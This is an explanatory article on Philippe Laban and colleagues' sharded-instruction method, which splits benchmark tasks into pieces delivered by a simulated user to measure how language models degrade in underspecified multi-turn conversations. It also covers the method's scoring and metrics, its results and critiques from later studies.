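# Sharded-Instruction Simulation: Philippe Laban's Method for Testing Language Models in Underspecified Multi-Turn Conversations

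## The problem, and how a complete instruction is split into shards

Benchmarks for large language models usually put the whole task into one message, but people who use these models often leave something out and add it later. Sharded-instruction simulation measures how much worse a model does when it receives the task in pieces. An experimenter splits an instruction from an existing benchmark into short messages called shards. A second language model then plays the user and sends the shards over several turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply to it. The experimenter scores the conversation against the benchmark's correct answer and compares the result with the tested model's score when it receives the complete instruction at once.

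Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research devised the method with Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) first described it in May 2025, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. A revised version with the same title (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and won one of its two Outstanding Paper awards. The award committee praised the experimental design in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). It mentioned concerns about the age of the models in the study, but judged that the method and conclusions remain relevant to newer models, though it cited no new measurements to support this.

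### How often users leave things out

An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information needed to determine the correct answer. Laban and colleagues base their claim that this is common partly on a study of chat logs by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. The researchers took a random sample of 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort them by how much was missing. More than 23% fell into the worst class, where a good answer depends on important facts that the user did not give. One such user wanted parking near 72nd Street but did not name the city. The figure depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which the researchers checked on synthetic queries. They suspect that novices leave out more, because many OpenAssistant users had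 practice writing prompts.

Herlihy and colleagues also found that GPT-4, the model they examined, mostly answered such queries directly instead of first asking a short clarifying question. They conjecture that this is partly because the people who rate replies during training see only one reply at a time, so a clarifying question looks unhelpful when they can't see what it leads to.

Laban and colleagues also cite *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which paid participants used a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Laban and colleagues report that users revealed the entire instruction 34% of the time. In *ChatBench*, however, 34% is the share of conversations in which the user's first real message restated the question almost exactly, the chatbot answered, and the user then submitted that answer. This excludes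 users who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer, so the share who stated everything was at least 34% and may have been a good deal higher. Chang and colleagues had also disabled copy-and-paste, reasoning that a person with a real question has it in their head and not on a screen.

A less quoted result from ChatBench seems to me-free of that problem and closer to the point.

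ChatBench also has more direct evidence, from questions that GPT-4o, working alone, got right in all 50 trials. In about 300 conversations, a person using GPT-4o still ended up with a wrong answer to one of these questions. In 69% of those conversations, the user had not opened with a near-exact restatement of the question. Often the user had asked a related but ambiguous question, such as a math problem missing a critical quantity.

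### Why earlier multi-turn tests missed it

Multi-turn tests existed before 2025, but most were episodic, meaning that the turns are related but each can be solved and graded separately. MT-Bench, an early and popular example, has two questions per conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses a language model as the grader and instructs it to focus on the answer to the second question. *MT-Eval* (2024), a longer benchmark by Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, has 168 dialogues with 1,170 turns, and in one of its four categories the user adds a new constraint at every turn. Such a test can catch a model that forgets an earlier instruction. But at each turn the user has already said everything the current request requires, so the model never has to hold back an answer for lack of information or abandon a guess that a later message contradicts.

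Laban and colleagues' second complaint is that earlier multi-turn tests used different tasks from the single-turn ones, which prevented a direct comparison. This is too strong for MT-Eval, because Kwan and colleagues built single-turn counterparts for three of its four categories. They found that all 11 models averaged lower over several turns, GPT-4 by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and Llama-2-chat-13B by 2.08. Sharding was therefore not the first method to pair the two settings, but it added a multi-turn version that stays underspecified until the last necessary detail arrives.

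### What a valid set of shards must satisfy

The paper's running example comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Jay is preparing for a snowball fight and wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight therefore melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. If a user gives Jay's rate and goal but doesn't mention the melting, a model may answer 3 hours, which fits what the user has said so far but is wrong for the full problem.

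Formally, let q be the complete instruction and Y* its correct output. Laban and colleagues break the content of q into a primary intent I and the clarifications that suffice to fix the answer:

C(q) = [I, (c1, …, cm)]

Here I is the question of how long Jay needs, the clarifications include the two rates and the target, and Y* is 5 hours. The breakdown has to be atomic, meaning that any other wording with the same content has the same correct output. A sharded instruction is then a list of shorter messages q′ = [s1, …, sk] with C(q′) = C(q). The number of shards k need not equal the number of clarifications m. Five properties make a sharded instruction valid:

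1. Information preservation. The shards together keep everything from the original that the task requires.
2. Clear initial intent. The first shard s1 states I, the overall goal, so the conversation always opens with what the user wants.
3. Order insensitivity. The remaining shards s2 to sk carry the same information in any order, which means that none of them may lean on another with a phrase like "the second number".
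4. Maximal sharding. Each shard introduces a single piece of information, and k is as large as the original allows.
5. Minimal transformation. The wording stays close to the original, without simplifying or interpreting it.

The last two conflict. The GSM8K question includes both the time and the target of 60 snowballs. To give the target its own shard, the first shard has to be a vaguer question about when Jay will be "ready".

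### From one problem to five shards

The process has four steps, and GPT-4o does most of the work in the first three.

In the first step, segmentation, the model receives the complete instruction and at least three worked examples for that kind of task, then marks the segments that carry separate pieces of content. Segments may not overlap, and some words can belong to none. The experimenters drop any instruction with fewer than three segments. In the snowball problem, the question is the fourth segment.

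Next, the model rephrases each segment as something a person might type in a chat, makes it understandable without the other segments, and moves the intent to the front. The table shows the result, along with the changes the researchers made by hand in the fourth step.

| Shard | After rephrasing | After manual editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight? | unchanged |
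| 2 | He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. | unchanged |
| 3 | He can build 20 snowballs in an hour. | He can make 20 snowballs per hour. |
| 4 | He wants 60 snowballs. | He's trying to get to 60 total. |
| 5 | Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. | The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes. |

Shard 2 doesn't affect the arithmetic. Splitting an instruction finely puts background details in shards of their own, so a turn in the later conversation may reveal nothing that helps solve the problem.

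The third step, verification, tests whether the rewriting lost anything. GPT-4o attempts the original instruction ten times (the FULL condition), the shards joined into a single bulleted message ten times (CONCAT), and the same message with every shard but the first in random order ten times. With P for the average score over ten runs, an instruction survives only if

P(CONCAT) ≥ 0.8 × P(FULL) and P(shuffled CONCAT) ≥ 0.8 × P(FULL).

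The first inequality tests whether the shards preserve the original information, and the second tests whether their order matters. If GPT-4o solves the original every time, it must solve each bulleted version at least eight times out of ten. With only ten runs, poor shards that cut the true success rate from 100% to 70% would still pass a single check about 38% of the time. The filter also removes the instructions on which rewording hurt GPT-4o most, so a CONCAT score close to FULL in the main experiment is partly a result of this selection.

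Manual inspection is the last step. In a web interface, an annotator sees the original instruction next to its shards and can edit, add or remove shards, or reject the instruction. Two of the paper's authors reviewed every instruction they kept. They also merged, split and reordered shards where the automatic version read unnaturally, which relaxes the requirement to produce as many shards as possible. Inspecting and editing took one to three minutes per instruction, about a tenth of the time Laban and colleagues estimate for writing the shards from scratch. Including work on prompts, they estimate about three hours per 100 finished instructions. The 2025 version gives a range of one to four hours for each task's set.

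### The six tasks

Laban and colleagues prepared between 92 and 120 instructions for each of six tasks, 627 in all.

| Task | What the model writes | Source of the instructions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval and LiveCodeBench | 100 |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | Spider | 107 |
| Actions | Calls to software tools | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 |
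| Math | The numerical answer to a word problem | GSM8K | 103 |
| Data-to-Text | A caption for a table | ToTTo | 120 |
| Summary | A summary of documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 |

The researchers selected instructions that could be split into several shards rather than sampling the benchmarks at random. They kept only 45 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems because the others were too simple to yield enough good shards, and took the rest of the Code set from LiveCodeBench. For Database, they left out the queries that Spider's creators had labelled easy, for much the same reason. For Actions, they used only the "parallel" portion of the source, where one request calls for several subtasks. The results therefore apply to instructions with several requirements, not to quick factual questions.

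Laban and colleagues say a suitable task should have three features. It should be generative, so that the model composes an answer rather than picking a label or copying a passage. It should be complex enough to split into three or more shards. And its solution should not decompose into separate parts, so that a new shard changes the whole answer, as the melting rate does for Jay. They hypothesize that models will do badly on tasks with these features. A seventh task, translation, offers some support, because a model can translate a few sentences at a time and the two models they tested did no worse when the instruction was sharded. Actions fits the third criterion less neatly than Math, since a request to play two artists breaks down into two tool calls, although the two are scored together.

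Data-to-Text and Summary instructions are split differently. Data-to-Text instructions come from ToTTo and already consist of separate fields, which the shards follow in this order: the plain table, the same table with certain cells highlighted, the title of the Wikipedia page it came from, the section title, and ten sample captions. For Summary, the researchers cut each collection from 100 documents to 20 so that they could include models with shorter context windows, then randomly divided the 20 into ten shards of two documents each. The first shard also contains the query and the required format.

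Neither task uses a language model to play the user. In Data-to-Text, the model is explicitly told to revise its caption at every turn, and in both tasks every reply counts as an attempt at the answer. The model has no option to wait, so it can't make the mistake of answering too early. A summary written after the third turn can also be a good summary of the six documents seen so far, so the summary task is closer to an episodic task than the snowball problem is. In the snowball problem, an answer given before the melting rate arrives is wrong.

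## Running and scoring a conversation with a simulated user

For Code, Database, Actions and Math, a program delivers the shards through a loop of language-model calls. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, plays the user, and the model under test replies as the assistant. Further calls to GPT-4o-mini check whether the reply contains an answer and extract it for scoring. Data-to-Text and Summary need neither the simulated user nor these further calls.

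### What the simulated user does

The first message carries the first shard. Before each later turn, GPT-4o-mini receives the conversation so far, the shards it has already revealed and the shards that remain. Its prompt describes a user who is "inherently lazy", in a hurry and not proactive. The main rules are:

- Reveal a shard if it would help the assistant get closer to an answer, and choose the most basic and currently most relevant one.
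- Reveal at most one shard per message, and never the same shard twice.
- Include everything the shard contains, but reword it.
- Make statements and never ask questions.
- If the assistant asks about something that isn't in the shards, reply with something like "I don't know" and reveal nothing.

GPT-4o-mini returns the number of the shard along with the message, so the program can update its lists.

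In preliminary experiments, Laban and colleagues found that assistants often asked about specific shards, so they did not use a fixed order, though it would have been simpler. If a model asks how fast the snowballs melt, the next message should give the melting rate. The order and wording of the shards therefore differ between runs of the same instruction.

These rules let the simulated user go several turns without revealing a shard, but the run continues until none are left. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) therefore makes the simulator reveal a shard after consecutive replies without a new one. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to cope with sharded conversations, instead limits conversation length and counts any conversation that reaches the limit as a failure.

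The assistant is given much less information than the user. Its system prompt, a message that precedes the conversation, contains only what the task requires, such as a database layout or a list of tools. It is not told that details will be missing or that more turns will follow. Laban and colleagues want to measure default behavior, and they argue that such a warning would be unrealistic because nobody knows in advance how a real conversation will go.

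The simulator's prompt also does not instruct it to tell the assistant when an answer is wrong. The next message normally just adds another detail. The researchers saw only rare corrections, such as a simulated user objecting to how the assistant had sorted something.

### Sorting and scoring the replies

After each reply, GPT-4o-mini receives the full specification and the last turn and sorts the reply into one of seven types. Laban and colleagues adapted these types from the categories Herlihy and colleagues used for their chat logs. The examples in the table are hypothetical replies to the question of how long Jay needs to make his snowballs.

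| Type | What the reply does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer attempt | Gives a complete answer | He needs 3 hours. |
| Clarification | Asks one short, specific question | How many snowballs does he want? |
| Interrogation | Asks several questions | What's his target, how fast is he, and do any melt? |
| Discussion | Discusses the problem without answering it | Divide the target by the number he gains per hour. |
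| Hedging | Gives different answers for different cases | 3 hours if none melt, 5 if eight melt each hour. |
| Refusal | Declines to answer and asks nothing | I don't have enough information. |
| Missing | Is empty | (blank) |

Only answer attempts receive a score. Under the classifier's prompt, a reply counts as an answer attempt only if it would leave the user with "an entirely final answer" if the conversation stopped there. A hedged reply that includes the right number receives no score, but it doesn't end the run either.

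GPT-4o-mini then copies the answer out of the reply word for word, because models often surround an answer with explanations or follow-up questions that could interfere with scoring. Each task uses the scorer from its original benchmark. For Math, the number must match the reference answer. For Code, the scorer runs the benchmark's tests on the function. For Database, it runs the model's query and a reference query on a fixed set of databases, and both must return the same results on each one. For Actions, it checks that the tool calls are equivalent to the reference. All four scorers give either 0 or 100.

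The other two tasks have graded scores from 0 to 100. Captions receive a BLEU score, which measures how much their word sequences overlap with human-written captions. A language model judges summaries on how many of the relevant points they cover and how well they cite the documents.

A correct answer ends the run. Otherwise the conversation goes on until a new turn is due and no shards remain.

### A conversation about pastries

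Laban and colleagues print one conversation in full. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has to work out the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Andrew has made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A regular roll has 600 calories, a regular muffin has 450, and a mini version has a third as many. The correct total is

200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000 calories.

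In the first message, the user asks only for the total. The model assumes four kinds of pastry (a chocolate croissant, a raspberry mille-feuille, a hazelnut tiramisu strip and an apple square) instead of asking what Andrew baked. It makes up calorie counts for all four.

When the user mentions the 200 cinnamon rolls, the model adds them as a fifth kind, assuming 85 calories each, or 17,000 in total. It adds the 300 muffins as a sixth kind, assuming 120 calories each, or 36,000 in total. On the fourth turn, the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the usual calories, and the model revisits the croissant and the three other pastries that the user never mentioned.

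The fifth message gives the calories in a regular roll, and the model correctly calculates 40,000 for the rolls. The sixth gives the calories in a regular muffin, and the model correctly calculates 45,000 for the muffins but doesn't add the two numbers. The extractor takes 45,000 as the answer, which scores 0. All six replies count as answer attempts, and none is correct.

The final answer doesn't include the invented pastries, but the model lost the goal from the first turn, which was a total for everything. Laban and colleagues think the early assumptions made the conversation needlessly complicated, which led the model to lose the goal. This is plausible, but one transcript can't show it, because a model this small might have lost the goal anyway.

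### Best attempt or final answer

The score of a run is the score of its best answer attempt:

S = max(s1, …, sT)

Here st is the score on turn t, and a reply that isn't an answer attempt adds nothing. This scoring rule favors SHARDED, the condition that reveals the shards one at a time. In FULL and CONCAT the model has one attempt, while a conversation with six shards gives it about six. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a model can earn credit for an early guess because it memorized the benchmark, because it guessed a missing detail correctly or because the scorer was lenient. They point out that models still do much worse in SHARDED, so the extra attempts can't explain the drop. This supports the direction of the result, but the rule probably makes the drop look smaller than it would if only the last answer counted.

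Some early successes are legitimate. The user might leave the remark about Jay's sister until last, but a model that already has both rates and the target has enough information to answer "5 hours" without it. In Code, a partial description can be enough to write a function that passes every test. *SeDT* (2026), which studies a method for making multi-turn conversations more reliable, gives such cases as a reason to stop at the first correct answer, because a later wrong answer would otherwise overwrite it.

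The overwriting matters for a real user, though. The program uses the answer key to stop once the model answers correctly, but a person without the key would keep adding details and could end up with a worse answer than the model gave two turns earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reuse the same 627 instructions but score only the last reply in every condition. Zheng and colleagues also describe their SHARDED score as a score for the final answer. *MT-OSC* (2026) usually accepts a correct answer from any turn, but uses the last turn for two tasks in which the model keeps refining its answer.

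If a conversation runs to the end, its final answer can't score higher than its best attempt. A study that scores final answers will therefore tend to find a larger gap between FULL and SHARDED than one that scores best attempts, even with the same models and shards, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, records both the first turn with a correct answer and whether the answer is still correct at the end. This distinguishes a model that never found the correct answer from one that found it but ended with a wrong one.

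### How often the simulation goes wrong

GPT-4o-mini can make mistakes in each of its roles. It might reveal two shards at once, mistake a question for an answer or copy out the wrong number. Laban and colleagues inspected conversations by hand for the four tasks that use it, with these results in percent:

| What they checked | All four tasks | Actions | Code | Math | Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
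| User message reveals exactly one whole shard | 96.0 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| User message fits the conversation | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Classifier picks the right reply type | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Extractor copies the right answer | 97.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Conversation is valid overall | 97.8 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |

The paper gives the size of this sample as 100, 200 and "several hundred" conversations in different places. The size affects how precise the estimate is. If 98% of 100 conversations were valid, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. With 200 conversations, the lower limit would be about 95%.

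The first four rows count individual messages or replies, and the last counts whole conversations. If the classifier gets about 5% of replies wrong and its errors are independent, more than a fifth of five-turn conversations contain at least one misclassified reply. Most errors did no harm. For example, the simulator sometimes corrected its own mistake later, or the extractor garbled an answer that was already wrong. Laban and colleagues conclude that simulation errors can't explain drops of more than about two points.

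Later work gives some reason for caution about the Math scores. *MT-OSC* found that the original scoring rule rejected some correct answers, particularly when the number didn't come at the end of the reply. When Zheng and colleagues rescored a fixed set of final Math replies without the classifier or the extractor, their trained model's lead over the untrained one grew from 12.2 to 16.9 points. Their classifier and extractor used a DeepSeek model instead of GPT-4o-mini, so this result is little evidence of the original study's error rate, but it shows that the scoring steps can change a comparison between two models by several points.

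### Averaged performance, aptitude and unreliability

The assistant normally runs at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in its choice of words, so the same instruction can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In the main experiment, Laban and colleagues run each instruction ten times for every model and condition. From the ten scores they calculate averaged performance P, the same mean that they used to verify the shards, along with aptitude A and unreliability U:

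A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They calculate all three for each instruction and average over instructions. A is meant to measure how well the model can do when a run goes well, and U is meant to measure how far a bad run falls below a good one. In FULL, the prompt is identical every time, so U reflects only the assistant's randomness. In SHARDED, U also reflects changes in the user's wording and the order of the shards.

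To show why the average isn't enough, Laban and colleagues imagine ten instructions with ten runs each. In FULL, the model always solves nine of the instructions and never solves the tenth, which gives P = 90, A = 90 and U = 0. In SHARDED, P falls to 60. This could happen in several ways:

| What falls | Successes in ten runs | P | A | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aptitude only | 10 on six instructions, 0 on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
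| Reliability only | 7 on six instructions, 6 on three, 0 on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 10 on three instructions, 6 on five, 0 on two | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper prints U = 60 in the last case, but the formula gives 50, because five instructions have mixed results and a U of 100 each, and the other five have a U of 0. The error doesn't affect the argument, which is that P doesn't distinguish between a model that can no longer solve some problems and one that now solves nearly all of them, but only some of the time.

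### Reading the measures on pass/fail tasks

On the four tasks where a run scores either 0 or 100, A and U behave in a way that their names don't suggest. With ten scores, a percentile usually falls between two of them, and a common convention is to interpolate linearly. The 10th percentile then lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, and the 90th lies one-tenth of the way from the second highest to the highest. For a single instruction, this gives:

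| Successes in ten runs | P | A | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

One failure in ten runs gives an unreliability score (U) of 10, and a second failure raises it to 100. Two successes are enough for a perfect aptitude score (A). If a model goes from solving an instruction in all ten runs to solving it in only two, its average score (P) falls by 80 points while A stays at 100.

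Averaged over many instructions, aptitude (A) is roughly the percentage that the model solves in at least two of ten runs. Unreliability (U) is roughly the percentage with at least two successes and at least two failures. A model with a 20% chance of solving each instruction on any run has an expected A of about 65. If a model's chance falls from 95% to 80% on every instruction, its expected U rises from about 12 to about 65, while A stays at practically 100.

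The paper's main conclusion is that SHARDED causes a small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability. On pass/fail tasks, this means that models can still solve most of the problems in some conversations but solve far fewer of them consistently. A small loss of aptitude doesn't mean that a model's typical ability is nearly intact. An average U of 50 could mean that half the problems have mixed results and the other half come out the same way every time, not that the score on each problem varies by 50 points. On Data-to-Text and Summary, where scores are graded, U is closer to an ordinary measure of how much quality varies.

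The values also depend on the number of runs. *SeDT* calculates the same measures from five runs per instruction. With linear interpolation, one failure in five runs gives U = 60, while two failures in ten give U = 100, even though the failure rate is the same.

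## Comparing the full, concatenated and sharded conditions

A low score in SHARDED is hard to interpret by itself, because the problem may be too difficult for the model or splitting the instruction may have damaged it. Laban and colleagues therefore run the same instructions in FULL and CONCAT as controls. In a smaller experiment, they add RECAP and SNOWBALL, two variants of SHARDED in which the user repeats earlier information.

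| Condition | User turns | Content of the last user message | Model's earlier replies in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FULL | One | The original instruction | None |
| CONCAT | One | All shards, as a bulleted list | None |
| SHARDED | Several | At most one new shard | All |
| SNOWBALL | Several | All earlier user messages and a new shard | All |
| RECAP | One more than SHARDED | All earlier user messages, as a list | All |

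### What each comparison holds fixed

FULL and CONCAT both give the model everything in one message, but the wording and layout differ. Jay's snowball problem is a short paragraph in FULL and a list of five points in CONCAT. If the shards had lost the melting rate, or the rewording had made the problem harder to follow, scores would be lower in CONCAT than in FULL.

CONCAT and SHARDED use the same shards but differ in when the model receives them. The simulated user also rewords each shard in SHARDED, while CONCAT keeps the text the researchers edited.

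CONCAT is most useful when the shards turn out to be easier or harder than the original. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that converse by voice, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% in FULL, 81.6% in CONCAT and 76.6% in SHARDED. Without CONCAT, the model would seem to benefit from getting the task in pieces, because the gain from the new wording hides the 5-point drop from CONCAT to SHARDED.

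### The main results from 2025

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. Every model scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL on every task it attempted. The average drop was 39%, with the smallest for Llama 4 Scout (34%) and the largest for OLMo-2-13B (50%). Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, with drops of 36% and 39%.

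Scores in CONCAT averaged about 95% of those in FULL, so lost information can't explain most of the drop in SHARDED. The 80% filter partly explains why CONCAT and FULL scores are so close, but it used only GPT-4o, and several other models had a smaller gap than GPT-4o did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher in CONCAT than in FULL. The three weakest models scored only 86% to 92% of their FULL results, which Laban and colleagues attribute to greater sensitivity to rewording.

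The 39% is an average of ratios, not a fall of 39 points. The scores for GPT-4.1 show the difference:

| GPT-4.1 | Code | Database | Actions | Data-to-Text | Math | Summary | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FULL | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 54.6 | 91.7 | 26.5 | 76.2 |
| CONCAT | 88.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 | 54.4 | 89.7 | 26.8 | 74.1 |
| SHARDED | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 28.6 | 70.7 | 13.3 | 49.0 |
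| SHARDED as % of FULL | 75.2 | 49.5 | 66.4 | 52.4 | 77.1 | 50.2 | 61.8 |

Laban and colleagues divide the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each task, then average the six ratios. The result is 61.8%, a drop of 38%. The mean score falls by 27 points, from 76 to 49, a drop of 36%. Averaging ratios gives more weight to tasks with low scores. GPT-4.1 loses only 13 points on Summary, but that is half its score, so it affects the average more than the 21 points lost on Math.

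In the paper's introduction, Laban and his coauthors give different figures for the result, a fall from 90% to 65%. These can't be averages over the six tasks, because even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages 78 in FULL.

Aptitude (A) fell by about 15% and unreliability (U) rose by 112%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because U started much lower. Averaged over the 15 models, A fell from 76 to 65 and U rose from 24 to 50. The 10th-percentile score, which represents a bad run, fell from 53 to 15. Strong models lost the most reliability. U rose from 13 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 49 to 56 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already unreliable in FULL.

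### Is the missing information to blame?

Laban and colleagues present CONCAT as a control showing that the drop is "due to multi-turn underspecification, not due to rephrasing". CONCAT does make rephrasing an unlikely cause, but "multi-turn underspecification" combines two changes. In SHARDED, the conversation has more turns, and the model lacks information in the early ones. As a result, the model's early replies, which may be wrong, also stay in the conversation. Comparing CONCAT with SHARDED can't separate the effects of these differences.

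The translation experiment has several turns but no missing information. Laban and colleagues took 30 German documents of ten sentences each, revealed two sentences per turn, and had the model translate everything so far into English at each turn. GPT-4o-mini's BLEU scores were 41.7 in FULL, 43.4 in CONCAT and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o's were 35.9, 38.5 and 40.9. Spreading a task over several turns doesn't lower scores on every task. However, translation also removes the need to revise earlier work, since the translation of the first two sentences still holds when the next two arrive. The experiment therefore can't show whether missing information or the need for revision causes the drop on other tasks.

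The Summary task complicates the explanation. It is close to an episodic task, yet GPT-4.1's score halves. Two problems in this task can arise without an early guess about a missing detail. Across the 15 models, summaries written on the eighth turn drew 20% of their citations from that turn's documents and only 8% each from those of the second and third turns. Models also often exceeded the 300-word limit in SHARDED, and the researchers trimmed the excess before scoring.

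#### From two shards to eight

Revealing one shard per turn may seem unnaturally slow, so Laban and colleagues tested whether using fewer, larger shards changed the results. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards into versions with one to seven. They ran each version ten times with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o, unreliability (U) was 19 when everything came at once and 49 with two shards, so a single early reply given without the full task was enough to make the results much less consistent.

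They conclude that the number of shards makes no major difference beyond that. This fits the GPT-4o-mini results reasonably well, where U was 32 with one shard, 45 with two and between 53 and 65 with more. But GPT-4o's U kept rising, to 65 with four shards and 71 with eight, while its aptitude stayed between 87 and 94 from two shards on. All 31 instructions were also more complex than average, so splitting a simpler request in two might do less harm.

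#### Repeating what the user said

If models merely forgot earlier messages, repeating them should help. SNOWBALL repeats all earlier user messages at every turn. RECAP runs a SHARDED conversation to the end, then adds a message that tells the model its earlier answers were wrong, lists everything the user said and asks it to try again. These are the mean scores over Code, Database, Actions and Math:

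| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovers about half of the gap between SHARDED and FULL. SNOWBALL recovers 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini, although Laban and colleagues give a range of 15–20%. They consider RECAP unrealistic because a real system doesn't know which turn will be the last. RECAP also gets an extra attempt, which can only raise a run's best score.

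GPT-4o scores 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT. The last message in RECAP restates the whole task, so forgetting what the user said can't fully explain the gap. The main remaining difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. Some of the gap could also come from wording, because RECAP repeats the simulated user's messages rather than the original shards.

#### A warning, and a lower temperature

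Laban and colleagues also added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt warning that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average over the same four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Code improved by 6.7 points, but Actions fell by 6.0. Stronger instructions might have more effect.

To test whether randomness explains the unreliability (U), Laban and his colleagues ran 40 instructions 20 times each at several temperatures. In FULL, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced U from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o and from 16.0 to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini. In SHARDED, U was still about 30 for both models when the assistant and the simulated user were both at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, tiny numerical differences in the hardware can change a word, and an early change can alter the rest of the conversation.

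The researchers' claim that lowering the temperature is ineffective is too strong. With the assistant and simulated user both at temperature 1, unreliability (U) was 41.0 for GPT-4o and 49.8 for GPT-4o-mini, and lowering both temperatures to 0 reduced it by more than a quarter. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's temperature mattered most. With the assistant at 0, lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 cut U from 51.0 to 30.5.

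### Do early answers cause the failures?

Laban and colleagues think models answer too soon, make assumptions about missing details and then rely on those assumptions. For Code and Math, they grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first 20% of turns and 64.4 when it came in the last 20%. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, so there was little to compare.

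This is a correlation, and the grouping itself probably creates part of it. A conversation ends with the first correct answer, so any run whose first attempt is correct goes into the latest group. An answer on the first turn can fall within the first 20% only if the conversation lasts at least five turns, so that answer must have been wrong. Some difference would therefore appear even if early answers did no harm. Harder instructions could also cause both earlier guesses and lower scores.

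A comparison of reply lengths has fewer of these problems because it compares runs of the same instruction by the same model. On Code, runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. Five of the six tasks showed this pattern; the exception was Actions, where the shortest averaged 41.5 and the longest 50.8. Even correct answers were longer in SHARDED than in FULL, with correct Code solutions averaging 850 characters against 668. This fits the idea that models build on old drafts instead of starting again, but replies could also be long because the conversation is already going badly.

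Models don't always rush to answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses sharded questions that require facts from several documents. When the models could retrieve documents, 40.7% of their replies were clarifying questions and 44.2% were answer attempts.

Training provides better evidence than grouping finished conversations. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back until the last turn and then answer as it would answer a complete instruction. Its SHARDED accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. This shows that a small model can recover much of the loss without learning to solve harder problems, but not how much waiting alone would help, because the training also changed the final answer.

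### Editing the model's earlier replies

A more direct test keeps the user's messages but changes the model's earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with the 103 sharded math problems in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. They replaced each earlier reply with a note that a response had been provided, and explained the note in a system prompt. Accuracy partly recovered. Among the problems that models now solved, they found cases where an invented detail had previously carried over from turn to turn. In one other case, faulty reasoning had led the model to call the problem impossible.

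Removing replies also shortens the conversation, which could help by itself. Huang and colleagues checked this on real chats with GPT-5.2. A language model judge had flagged 96 cases in which the reply ignored the user's latest request in favor of earlier material, reused bad code or repeated a false fact. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge flagged none of the new replies, so length alone was clearly not the problem. But the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, which the replacement had removed, so this result is weak evidence that the new replies were good. In the same study, removing earlier replies from real chats modestly lowered quality, as judged by GPT-5.

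Li and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026, using all six tasks and five models. They took 2,973 finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). The average gap between FULL and SHARDED in their study is about 19 points, so removing the earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of it.

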